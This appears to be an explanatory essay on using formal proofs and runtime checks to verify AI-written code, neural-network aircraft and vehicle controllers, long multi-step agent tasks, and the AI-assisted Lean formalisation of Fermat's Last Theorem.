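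Some methods that are easier than proof can prevent some of these errors. Languages such as Java and Rust normally insert a bounds check wherever a program reads from a list, so that a bad read stops the program in an orderly way instead of causing a dangerous memory error. For most generated code, asking the model to write in one of these languages is the obvious first step. But the program can still stop at a bad moment, and only a proof rules that out. Proofs are also attractive for old C libraries, where the alternative is to rewrite them.

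The project is better evidence about the cost of proofs than about the quality of AI-written code. The libraries already existed, and Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years, which suggests that people wrote much of the faulty code.

### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

The usual benchmark for the effort of verification is seL4, a microkernel (an operating system kernel kept as small as possible). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort of verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Specialists wrote about 23 lines of proof for every line of program. Few companies could afford this, and even fewer had software that stayed the same long enough to make it worthwhile.

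EconoTimes reports that the work on the 123 libraries took a few weeks, and Anthropic's post lists 15 authors. If all 15 had worked full-time for four weeks, the total would be a little over one person-year, excluding computing costs and any earlier work on the tools. This rough guess is far below 20 person-years, and it covers many more programs.

However, the two projects proved different kinds of things. The seL4 proof establishes that the kernel meets a detailed specification written for it. The new proofs mostly establish that programs do not crash, which is a much weaker property, so the comparison does not show that the price of the same kind of proof fell twentyfold. Line counts are no better as a measure, because machine-written proofs about individual instructions are very long and nobody has a reason to shorten them.

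Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, found that the agent could complete many difficult proof steps but needed an expert as its "project manager". In December 2025, Kleppmann's *Prediction* argued that AI would make verification much cheaper, partly because a model's mistakes in a proof do no harm, since the checker rejects a bad proof and the model tries again. By May 2026, GPT-5.4 could solve 95 percent of the 423 tasks in Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*. Each task supplied a specification in Lean and asked for a program with a proof that it met the specification. The model had up to 50 attempts or steps per task and could search a library of known results.

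Supplying the specification removes a large part of the job. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus argue that writing proofs is no longer the bottleneck and that the hard part is now deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but the results above support it, since the fastest progress has come where a specification already existed.

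### Wrong behaviour needs its own specification

To reject the version of `find` that always returns 0, the gate needs a specification of what `find` is for. If *r* is the result of searching the list *xs* for the value *t*, three conditions are enough:

```
0 ≤ r ≤ length(xs)
for every position j < r:  xs[j] ≠ t
if r < length(xs):  xs[r] = t
```

Searching [7, 8, 9] for 9 with the faulty function gives *r* = 0. The last condition requires the value at position 0 to be 9, but it is 7, so no proof exists. The repaired loop satisfies the specification. Its invariant is that *i* never exceeds the length of the list and no position before *i* holds *t*. This is true at the start, when there are no earlier positions, and it stays true because the loop advances only when `xs[i]` is not *t*. When the loop stops, it has either found *t* or reached the end.

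This specification is about as long as the function, and any programmer could write it. A payroll program would be harder to specify, because someone would have to state precisely how overtime, sick leave and tax interact, and in many companies nobody has written that down.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which a program's behaviour conflicts with its implicit rules. These bugs rarely cause a crash, so the tools that find memory errors usually miss them, and tests often do too. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* examines bugs from SWE-Bench, a collection of programming tasks taken from open-source projects, which later fixed the bugs. In the selected cases, a formal specification could distinguish the faulty code from the repaired code, while both versions passed the project's own tests. But the repairs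 were already known, which makes it much easier to choose the right property to specify. The cases show that a specification can catch such bugs, but they don't show whether anyone would have written it beforehand.

Sometimes a suitable specification already exists. The published standard RFC 1950 defines the zlib data format, and according to OpenNET, the Anthropic project also used Claude to prove that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to it. File formats, network protocols and cryptographic algorithms often have standards like this, but most business software does not.

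The same technology can also be used, with less effort, to look for bugs. Anthropic tested four ways of having language models look for logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of one of Anthropic's software kits, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Neither method can show that no bugs remain, as a required proof is meant to, but either may be enough for a program where occasional mistakes are acceptable.

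### Forge: robot controllers with three verifiers

The projects so far mostly concern existing code or small exercises. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, tested what happens when a model writes a whole controller for a robot and has to get it past formal verification. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and accepting the generated code with little review.) Their system, Forge, gives Claude Opus 4.8 a list of requirements and has it write the controller in Java. Forge then translates the Java into three formal models and checks each with a different tool:

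- Dafny checks every switch between operating modes against a contract, which states what must be true before and after the switch.
- FDR4 searches the controller's possible behaviour for deadlocks, where it can no longer respond to anything, and for endless internal loops.
- Isabelle, a proof assistant, proves that every mode has a way to continue and that certain invariants always hold.

If a check fails, Forge turns the failure into an instruction for Claude, which edits the code and tries again. Wei and colleagues compared this with attempts in which Claude wrote the controller once, without feedback.

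| Controller | Requirements | Lines of Java | Unaided attempts that compiled | Unaided attempts verified | Verified with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRanger, a ground robot that turns at obstacles | 23 | 221 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Last Response Engine, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle | 51 | 613 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Chemical Detector, a robot that looks for the source of a gas leak | 81 | 618 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 |

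None of the 30 unaided attempts passed, while all 15 runs with feedback did, after two or three rounds. To test whether this improvement depended on the verifiers' results, Wei and colleagues did another 15 runs in which Claude saw compiler errors and similar messages but not those results. In all 15, the final code failed at least one verifier.

The experiment does not show how many of the rejected controllers were unsafe, so we cannot conclude that all 30 unaided ones were dangerous. Eleven of the unaided controllers did not compile, so nobody could have run them by accident. All ten SRanger attempts failed in Dafny and Isabelle, apparently because each contained a clock name that clashed with a reserved word in the formal tools, a problem that affects the verification but not the robot. In one of the runs with feedback, Isabelle flagged a final mode in which the Chemical Detector had nothing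 left to do, which Wei and colleagues call benign at the level of the Java code.

Although the requirements were specific to each robot, much of what the verifiers established in the successful runs is general: the controller is consistent with itself and does not get stuck. The robots come from published case studies, and members of the team had modelled one of them before. But Wei and colleagues wrote the structured requirements themselves, because the existing descriptions were too loose or in the wrong form. Forge then derives the contracts and models automatically from the Java Claude wrote. Suppose a robot is required to turn when an obstacle is half a metre away, but Claude writes five metres. The contract would also contain five metres, and the controller would probably pass. A separate step checks that each requirement has code meant to implement it, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge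 that this step detects missing implementations, not incorrect ones.

The sample is small. Even if the feedback loop failed 18 percent of the time, a set of 15 runs would have about a one in twenty chance of all succeeding. The runs cover only three controllers, all of a similar type, written by one model in a restricted form of Java that Forge can translate. They are good evidence that verifier feedback helps with controllers like these, but they can't support a success rate for other software. No one has proved that the translation from Java to the formal models is faithful, and Wei and colleagues offer their results as evidence for a human engineer to review, not as certification.

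Even so, checking took only about two to fifteen minutes per run, not counting the time Claude spent writing, and the developer never had to read a formal model.

### AI-written code in critical infrastructure

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how much AI-written code runs in power grids, water systems, hospitals or transport. The available figures are for other software. Wei and colleagues cite a report from the start-up investor Y Combinator that a quarter of the companies in its Winter 2025 batch had codebases that were 95 percent AI-generated. That is a poor guide to infrastructure of this kind, because start-ups rarely run it and they adopt new tools quickly.

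Certification should keep some unchecked code out of use. The standards for aircraft software (DO-178C), industrial safety systems (IEC 61508) and cars (ISO 26262) all call for traceable evidence that safety-critical software meets its requirements. Wei and colleagues argue that generated code accepted with minimal review cannot meet these standards. However, the standards do not forbid AI-written code that comes with this evidence, and hospitals and grid operators also depend on a great deal of ordinary software that the standards do not cover.

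There also seems to be no well-documented public case of AI-written code causing harm in critical infrastructure. None of the CrowdStrike, PocketOS and Amazon incidents is known to have come from AI-written code. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote a faulty line, and companies have little reason to disclose it.

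## Learned controllers for aircraft and vehicles

A controller turns sensor readings into commands for a machine. Its specification is often easier to write than a payroll program's because the dangerous states are physical. For example, two aircraft should never pass within 500 feet of each other, and a car should never hit what is in front of it. Engineers also know fairly well how aircraft turn and how cars brake, which provides part of the world model. More of what a proof gate needs is therefore available here than in most business software.

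Many new controllers are neural networks, which are harder to check than the robot controllers that Forge checked. Those were Java programs with named modes and readable conditions. A neural network is a long list of numbers produced by training, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them.

### What the ACAS Xu networks compute

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks a nearby aircraft and advises the drone to turn left, turn right or carry on. Its designers worked out the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about storing it on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. The networks were an early prototype, but they became the standard test case for neural network verification.

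The system has seven inputs. Two, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are at the same height, determine which of the 45 networks to use. The other five go into that network: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores five options, and the system advises the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

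Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but its inputs vary continuously, so no number of simulations can cover them all. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties for whole ranges of inputs.

Each network has 300 units, and each unit adds up weighted inputs and outputs the sum or zero, whichever is larger. Fixing which units output zero reduces the rest of the network to linear arithmetic, which standard methods handle easily. But there are up to 2³⁰⁰ ways to choose those units. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. Fixing about a tenth of the units often settled all the others. If the search ends without finding a violation, the property holds.

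| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set limit | 45 | Held on 41, timed out on 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
| If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all |
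| The same, if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying away more slowly | 42 | Held on all |
| Four rules that require particular advice in a particular region | 1 each | All held |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |

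Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score badly even when the intruder is far away. The fault was therefore in the property. The failure in the last row was a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining. Simulations had already revealed that discrepancy, so finding it did not require a proof.

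Proving the first property on 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing in total. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors but did not claim that the tool was strictly sound.

### Correct advice that comes too late

None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft will miss each other. The third, which held on all 42 networks, applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder is approaching at 960 feet per second or more. The two aircraft are then closing at over 1,900 feet per second, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a turn of 3 degrees per second moves the drone sideways by less than 30 feet. If the two are at the same height, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises.

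Properties like this are called open-loop, because they concern a single run of the network. To prove that the aircraft stay apart, a closed-loop analysis has to follow the whole cycle, in which the network gives advice, the aircraft turns, its position changes, and the network gives new advice. This requires a world model. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) describes such an analysis for two simplified systems, and both passed. But as *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pointed out, there was still no proof that the 45 ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions from every starting position.

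The networks could not have been proved safe. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted the proof under generous assumptions: the sensors were perfect, the drone followed all advice instantly, and the intruder flew in a straight line at constant speed. They worked backwards from all the possible near-collisions, which they divided into about 1.27 million small groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and whether the networks would have given the advice that led there, then repeated the step. The system was unsafe if any sequence led back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin, and safe if every sequence ended before that. To keep the number of possibilities finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, and they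 replayed any failure on the original networks without rounding.

They usually found a near-collision within a minute, and the original networks failed too. In one case, a slow drone started to turn as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get clear in time. In another, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

That second failure exposes a weakness in how developers had judged the system. They compared the number of near-collisions with and without it across many simulated encounters. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

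Bak and Tran got a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Those speeds start at about 680 miles per hour, much faster than most drones fly, and the proof covers only the version of the system with rounded inputs. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found another near-collision in the original system.

Bak and Tran also tried ordinary simulation, using random encounters and the same assumptions. When the aircraft stayed at the same height, each batch of 1.5 million simulations produced about 17 near-collisions, enough to show that the networks were unsafe. When the aircraft were converging in height, most batches produced none. The backward search found a failure at 882 feet per second, but across 150 million simulated level encounters, no drone flying faster than about 452 feet per second had a near-collision,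 so an engineer relying on simulation might have declared higher speeds safe.

The same kind of fault appeared in a related system that advises pilots to climb or descend. In an example from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), the network first advises a climb and then unsafely advises a descent. These results concern research prototypes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that the open-source networks that many later studies use are proofs of concept inspired by early versions of the real systems, so their failures are not evidence about equipment now in service.

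### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The original ACAS Xu properties are no longer a challenge. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools either proved the property or found a counterexample in all 186 ACAS Xu cases, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The cases include the property about strong turns on which Reluplex timed out.

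The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all 18 cases for this network, but each case concerned only whether changing certain pixels in one picture could change the classification. Such a proof doesn't establish that the network recognises pedestrians, because nobody can write down in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so its specification could at least describe the danger directly.

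Closed-loop proofs still cover much smaller networks. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses nine standard closed-loop problems. The controller in one, a cruise control problem, has five layers of 20 units, and another controller has two hidden layers of 25 units.

The verifiers can also be wrong. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer in the main part of the competition, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. For a set of 50 cruise-control cases, α,β-CROWN reported that 34 properties held, while two other tools reported that 17 failed. These add up to 51, so the tools must have disagreed about at least one case. The competition penalised no tool for this, presumably because it accepts some counterexamples that fall just within a small rounding tolerance. A proof gate would need a checkable proof with each result, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs from the tools as a longer-term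 goal.

### The simplex design: prove only that you can still recover

Proving a large controller safe in every situation may be unnecessary. The gate can let it act freely as long as a simpler controller could still bring the machine back to safety afterwards. Engineers call this the simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex method in linear programming), and *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 1997. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers safely on critical systems. It has three parts: a capable but unverified controller, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

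In the original design, engineers must verify the fallback controller and the switching rule in advance, which is hard for complicated machines. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need to verify the fallback. In their version, the fallback has to supply a complete backup plan at every step, and the gate checks the plan:

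```
at every step:
    u    = the command the capable controller wants
    plan = u, then the fallback's backup commands
    if plan is safe from here on, forever:
        stored = plan
    carry out the next command in stored
```

If the gate accepts a plan, the machine follows the capable controller for one step. If the gate rejects the plan, or the check takes too long, the machine continues with the plan the gate accepted earlier. That plan is still safe, because the gate already checked it to the end. So as long as the machine starts with a safe plan, it always has one, even if both controllers are faulty. Mehmood and colleagues prove this by induction, as in the proof that at least one copy of PocketOS's data would always exist.

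Checking that a plan stays safe forever can be manageable because many plans end somewhere safe. A car can pull over and stop, and a drone can land. Aircraft that can't stop could fly in separate circles until a person intervenes. The gate also has to let the machine do its job. If it rejected every plan, the aircraft would be safe but would keep circling. Mehmood and colleagues show that the capable controller stays in control throughout if its commands always leave a way to recover, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the gate accepts every safe plan.

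They tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters, using the ACAS Xu networks as the fallback. The networks were designed for two aircraft, and when three flew towards the same point, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. With the gate set to require 1,500 feet, the closest pair stayed 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet. The gated version also interfered less. In a four-aircraft test that both versions passed, the networks alone pushed the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while the gated version let them pass at 1,600 feet and stay closer to their intended routes.

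These results show that a gate can make good use of unreliable controllers. But the gate predicted the aircraft's movements with the same model that the simulation used, so the simulation didn't test how well the gate works when its world model is wrong.

### A car that needs 42.8 metres

Suppose a neural network is driving a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback controller simply brakes at 5 m/s². A car at speed *v* that brakes at a rate *b* travels *v*²/(2*b*) before it stops, so the fallback needs 20²/10 = 40 metres.

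The network now asks to accelerate at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second. Before allowing it, the gate works out what would happen if the fallback had to take over immediately afterwards:

- During the tenth of a second, the car covers 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s.
- Braking from 20.2 m/s takes 20.2²/10 = 40.80 metres.
- In total, the car needs about 42.8 metres.

If the obstacle is 42 metres away, the gate refuses. The fallback brakes, and the car stops with 2 metres to spare.

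A cruder rule that forbade acceleration only within 40 metres of an obstacle, because the car can stop in that distance, would have failed. It would allow the car to accelerate at 42 metres. A tenth of a second later the car would have 39.99 metres left and need 40.8 to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at nearly 3 m/s. The rule fails because safety depends on the car's state after the action, and the rule tests only the state before it.

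As with the PocketOS rule, engineers can do the proof once. Here they prove that the formula always leaves enough room to stop, and the car then only has to compare two numbers.

Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s². The fallback then needs 20²/8 = 50 metres to stop. The gate blocks acceleration at 42 metres, as before, and the fallback brakes as hard as it can, but the car hits the obstacle at 8 m/s. The proof was valid, but the world model it relied on had the wrong braking rate.

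A simple rule that the car must always keep 60 metres clear at this speed would have prevented the crash without any proof. But on dry roads, the rule would keep the car much farther from the one in front than the 43 metres that the proof would show is enough. For a delivery robot at walking pace, a generous margin may have no drawback, and a proof adds little. Proofs are more useful where space or time is short, as when aircraft must pass close to each other.

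### Neural certificates

The proof about the car relies on the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. As long as this difference is zero or more, the car can still stop in time. The gate rejects any action that would make the difference negative, and braking keeps it constant. Control engineers call this kind of function a safety certificate. It serves the same purpose as the invariant in the `find` example.

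For a machine with many interacting parts, researchers may be unable to find a suitable formula. They can instead train a neural network to act as the certificate, called a neural certificate. Training doesn't guarantee that the result is correct, so a verifier has to establish, for all possible states, that the certificate accepts only safe ones and that the controller never takes the machine from an accepted state to a rejected one. In the 2026 competition, the best tools settled all 12 cases of this kind, for control problems with two to six variables. Six certificates were valid and six were not, which shows why they need to be checked. The collection includes both early and refined versions of certificates, so these results don't show how often training fails.

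### Monitoring the assumptions

Runtime monitoring checks whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold while the machine is running. The car's monitor could compare its actual braking with the rate the proof assumed. After half a second of braking at 5 m/s², the car should have slowed to 17.5 m/s. On the wet road it is still moving at 18 m/s, so the monitor can detect the mismatch. By then it is too late, because the car needs 40.5 metres to stop and has only 32.5 left.

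The monitor is much more useful if it detects the wet road earlier, for instance from wheel slip at the previous junction. The gate can then assume 4 m/s² and block acceleration unless the car has at least 53 metres. Monitoring helps with assumptions that the car can test before its safety depends on them. It would still detect a patch of ice just in front of the obstacle too late.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this idea to a physical robot. Their system keeps several fallback controllers and, as conditions change, works out the states from which each can safely recover. The robot had to follow a path under the control of a neural network trained to imitate another controller. They tested the system first in a simple simulation, then in a detailed one that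 included effects missing from the design model, and finally on the robot. The system kept the robot safe even when they deliberately introduced faults. Following a path is a modest task, but the hardware test is valuable because a real robot never matches its model exactly.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes verifying a certificate while the machine runs, which avoids having to prove it for every possible state beforehand. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise recommends monitors and verified fallbacks as a practical complement to advance proofs, while complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts remains infeasible.

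Perception is harder to monitor. The gate used the 42-metre distance to the obstacle without checking it. If the camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky, the gate approves full speed, and the car's motion looks normal until the impact. False sensor readings also contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the simplex idea to perception by having a learned component and a safety component work together. This should help when the two fail in different circumstances, but it doesn't prove that the road is clear.

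The world model also has to make assumptions about other people. If it allows for a pedestrian to step off the pavement at any moment, the car can hardly move in a city, but if it assumes that pedestrians stay where they are, the proof doesn't cover a child who runs into the road. A more achievable specification is that the car never causes a collision as long as others behave within stated limits. This is weaker than a promise of no accidents, and engineers would have to choose the limits from evidence about how people behave.

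### Verified predictions for a power grid

Much of the physics is also known for power grids, another of ARIA's interests. Grid operators regularly solve a large optimisation problem to decide how much each generator should produce, and neural networks can predict the solution. The 2026 competition included nine networks for this task, with up to 680,000 parameters. The tools had to determine whether a prediction could break the grid's limits by more than a set tolerance when demand varied within a given range. The limits covered the balance of power at each point, the load on transmission lines, generator output and voltage.

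α,β-CROWN proved that the predictions stayed within tolerance in 62 of the 69 cases. It found violations in 6 and could not settle the last one. The average time limit was ten minutes per case, which might be acceptable for a plan made an hour ahead but not for a response to a sudden fault.

The checks covered single predictions and were done offline, and nobody connected the networks to a grid. Ladner and colleagues also note that the variations in demand do not exactly match physical laws. The proofs depend on up-to-date limits. A network proven to respect a transmission line's normal limit could still cause an outage if the line needs maintenance, as in the example Shah and colleagues imagine.

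## Long tasks in which small mistakes add up

An agent that tidies thousands of customer records or reworks a large program takes many steps. All are within its permissions, and nearly all are correct. The harm comes from the few wrong steps, especially if later steps build on them. A gate could check each step before the agent takes the next one.

### The arithmetic of 1,000 steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of the other steps, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 99 percent, the agent completes a 10-step task about 90 percent of the time, a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time and a 1,000-step task about 0.004 percent of the time.

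Now put a gate after each step. It accepts every correct step, catches a share *c* of the wrong ones, and makes the agent try again after each rejection. An attempt can end in three ways:

- It is correct and the gate accepts it, with probability *p*.
- It is wrong and gets through, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*).
- It is wrong and the gate catches it, with probability (1 − *p*)*c*. The agent then tries again.

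Only the first two outcomes let the agent move on, so the chance that an accepted step is wrong is:

```
(1 − p)(1 − c) / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))
```

With *p* and *c* both at 0.99, this is 0.0001 / 0.9901, or about one in 9,900. The 1,000-step task now succeeds about 90 percent of the time and takes about ten retries. Without a gate, the agent would have to get 99.99 percent of its steps right to do as well.

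The result depends heavily on *c*, and the specification limits how high *c* can go. Suppose an agent enters invoices into a company's accounts, and the specification requires every entry to balance. The gate will catch an entry that doesn't balance, but not a balanced entry that charges the wrong client. If one error in ten is of the second kind, *c* cannot exceed 0.9, however good the checker is.

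| Share of errors caught (*c*) | Wrong steps per 1,000 accepted | Chance that 1,000 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 99% |

Under the formula, a test suite or human reviewer that catches 90 percent of errors does as well as a proof gate whose specification covers 90 percent of them, because the formula does not depend on how errors are caught.

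The calculation also assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors don't make later errors more likely, and that each retry is independent and has the same odds. It doesn't account for recovery. An agent can make a mistake at step 200, repair it at step 300 and still complete the task, so *p*ⁿ can be too pessimistic. A real proof gate will also reject some correct steps because the agent can't find a proof, and the task stalls if this keeps happening at one step.

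### Are the errors independent?

If long tasks consist of many steps with independent errors, success rates should fall exponentially with task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found roughly this pattern in data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and measured each task's length by how long it took a human. In Ord's model, the chance of failure is constant for each minute of human work, so every agent has a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks.

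Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent METR had measured at the time, had a half-life of 59 minutes, meaning that it succeeded on about half of tasks of that length. Ord's model implies that it should succeed 80 percent of the time on 19-minute tasks, while METR's own estimate for that success rate was 15 minutes. The model implies 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about 50 seconds or less.

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on, and the rate fell for every model. Ord accepted this result and gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Compared with a constant rate, a falling one implies that agents are more likely to complete very long tasks and less likely to complete short ones. On Hamilton's curve, a typical agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-hour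 task is 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about three seconds. The curve METR uses fits slightly better and gives a task length about twenty times longer. Ord calls these high-reliability estimates "deeply uncertain", though they matter most for preventing accidents.

The falling failure rate may not mean that individual tasks become safer as they run. Suppose half of all tasks have a 20 percent risk of failure every minute and the other half have a 1 percent risk. In the first minute, the average risk is 10.5 percent. After ten minutes, most of the surviving runs are on the easy tasks, so the average risk is down to 3 percent, although the risk in each task hasn't changed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that we can't tell from curves like METR's whether the risk during each task stays constant, as in this example, falls or rises.

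Zhao therefore tested the same steps inside shorter and longer tasks. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to work through a chain of small sums in which each sum used the previous result. Zhao made 100 chains of 48 sums, also gave the model the first 24 sums of each chain as a separate task, and ran each version eight times. The model got the first 24 sums right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more followed. Its average error rate per step on those 24 sums rose from about 0.6 to 1.4 percent.

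The effect appeared in three further experiments, including one on a second model, gpt-oss-20b. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to be its largest cause. Both models are small, and larger ones may do better, but for these two the 99 percent in the formula would fall as the task grew.

One mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word at a time and asked the model to keep a running total of the numbers. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best in this first test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

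To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the model made a new mistake at turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried over from earlier steps did not count as new mistakes. Larger models handled a long, correct history better, but errors in the history still affected them.

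Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, and most current agents use such models. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80 percent accuracy. But both of Zhao's models also reasoned before answering and still did worse on longer tasks.

These results are a reason to check every step, not only the finished work. A gate that catches a mistake early keeps it out of the history that later steps build on, as long as the software also deletes the rejected attempt. When Sinha and colleagues removed earlier turns from the history, the models made fewer new mistakes. Telling the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

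Retries are less reliable than the formula assumes. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if runs were independent. An agent that fails a step once may therefore keep failing it. A proof gate would then probably stop the task, which is usually better than letting it finish wrongly.

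### Fermat's Last Theorem, checked at every step

Mathematics shows what is possible when a computer checks every step. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a computer-checkable version in the proof assistant Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, this took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean.

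The finished proof has 29,511 theorems. If the agents had worked without a checker and had a 99.9 percent chance of getting each theorem right, the chance of getting them all right would have been about one in seven trillion.

The agents broke the theorem into a tree of smaller statements. To prove a statement, an agent could assume the ones directly below it, which other agents then had to prove. Lean checked each proof, and the agent had to try again if the check failed. A false statement could waste the agents' time, but it could not make the final theorem wrong, because Lean would reject any proof of it.

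Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. On the last day, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma because it had argued its way through a case without computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample. The reviews saved work, but the correctness of the result depended only on Lean.

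Requiring proofs doesn't keep a project organised, though. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that maintained the tree of statements and showed which ones still needed proofs.

Checking each step separately can also miss circular reasoning. If statement A relies on B and B relies on A, both proofs can pass even though neither statement has been established. The platform compiled every proof separately, so when it first marked the theorem as proved, an agent warned the team that this was not yet a full check. The team then recompiled everything outside the platform as a single Lean project and checked the whole proof with a second, independently written checker.

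The second checker was a sensible precaution. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a bug that let the security company "prove" the theorem in Lean. Lean's ordinary evaluator and its faster compiled code gave different results for the same piece of text, which produced a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed the memory fault behind the bug within about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days. Anthropic's proof did not depend on the faulty part, because proofs that use the compiled code need an extra axiom and Anthropic's uses only Lean's three standard ones.

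### What people still had to check

Lean guarantees that a theorem follows from the axioms as written, but not that the theorem is the one people meant. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this is easy to check because the statement takes one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. People wrote that line, and a separate tool confirmed that the agents had proved exactly that statement. The same build also derived the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

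The agents wrote many of the definitions used in the intermediate steps, including those for modular curves, and took others from Mathlib and from earlier projects by human mathematicians. A mistake in one of these definitions could not weaken the final theorem, because the theorem's statement doesn't mention them. But it could mislead someone who used an intermediate result elsewhere. For instance, the theorems labelled "Ribet" and "Mazur" are restricted versions of those mathematicians' results, and the project warns in its documentation against citing them as the general theorems.

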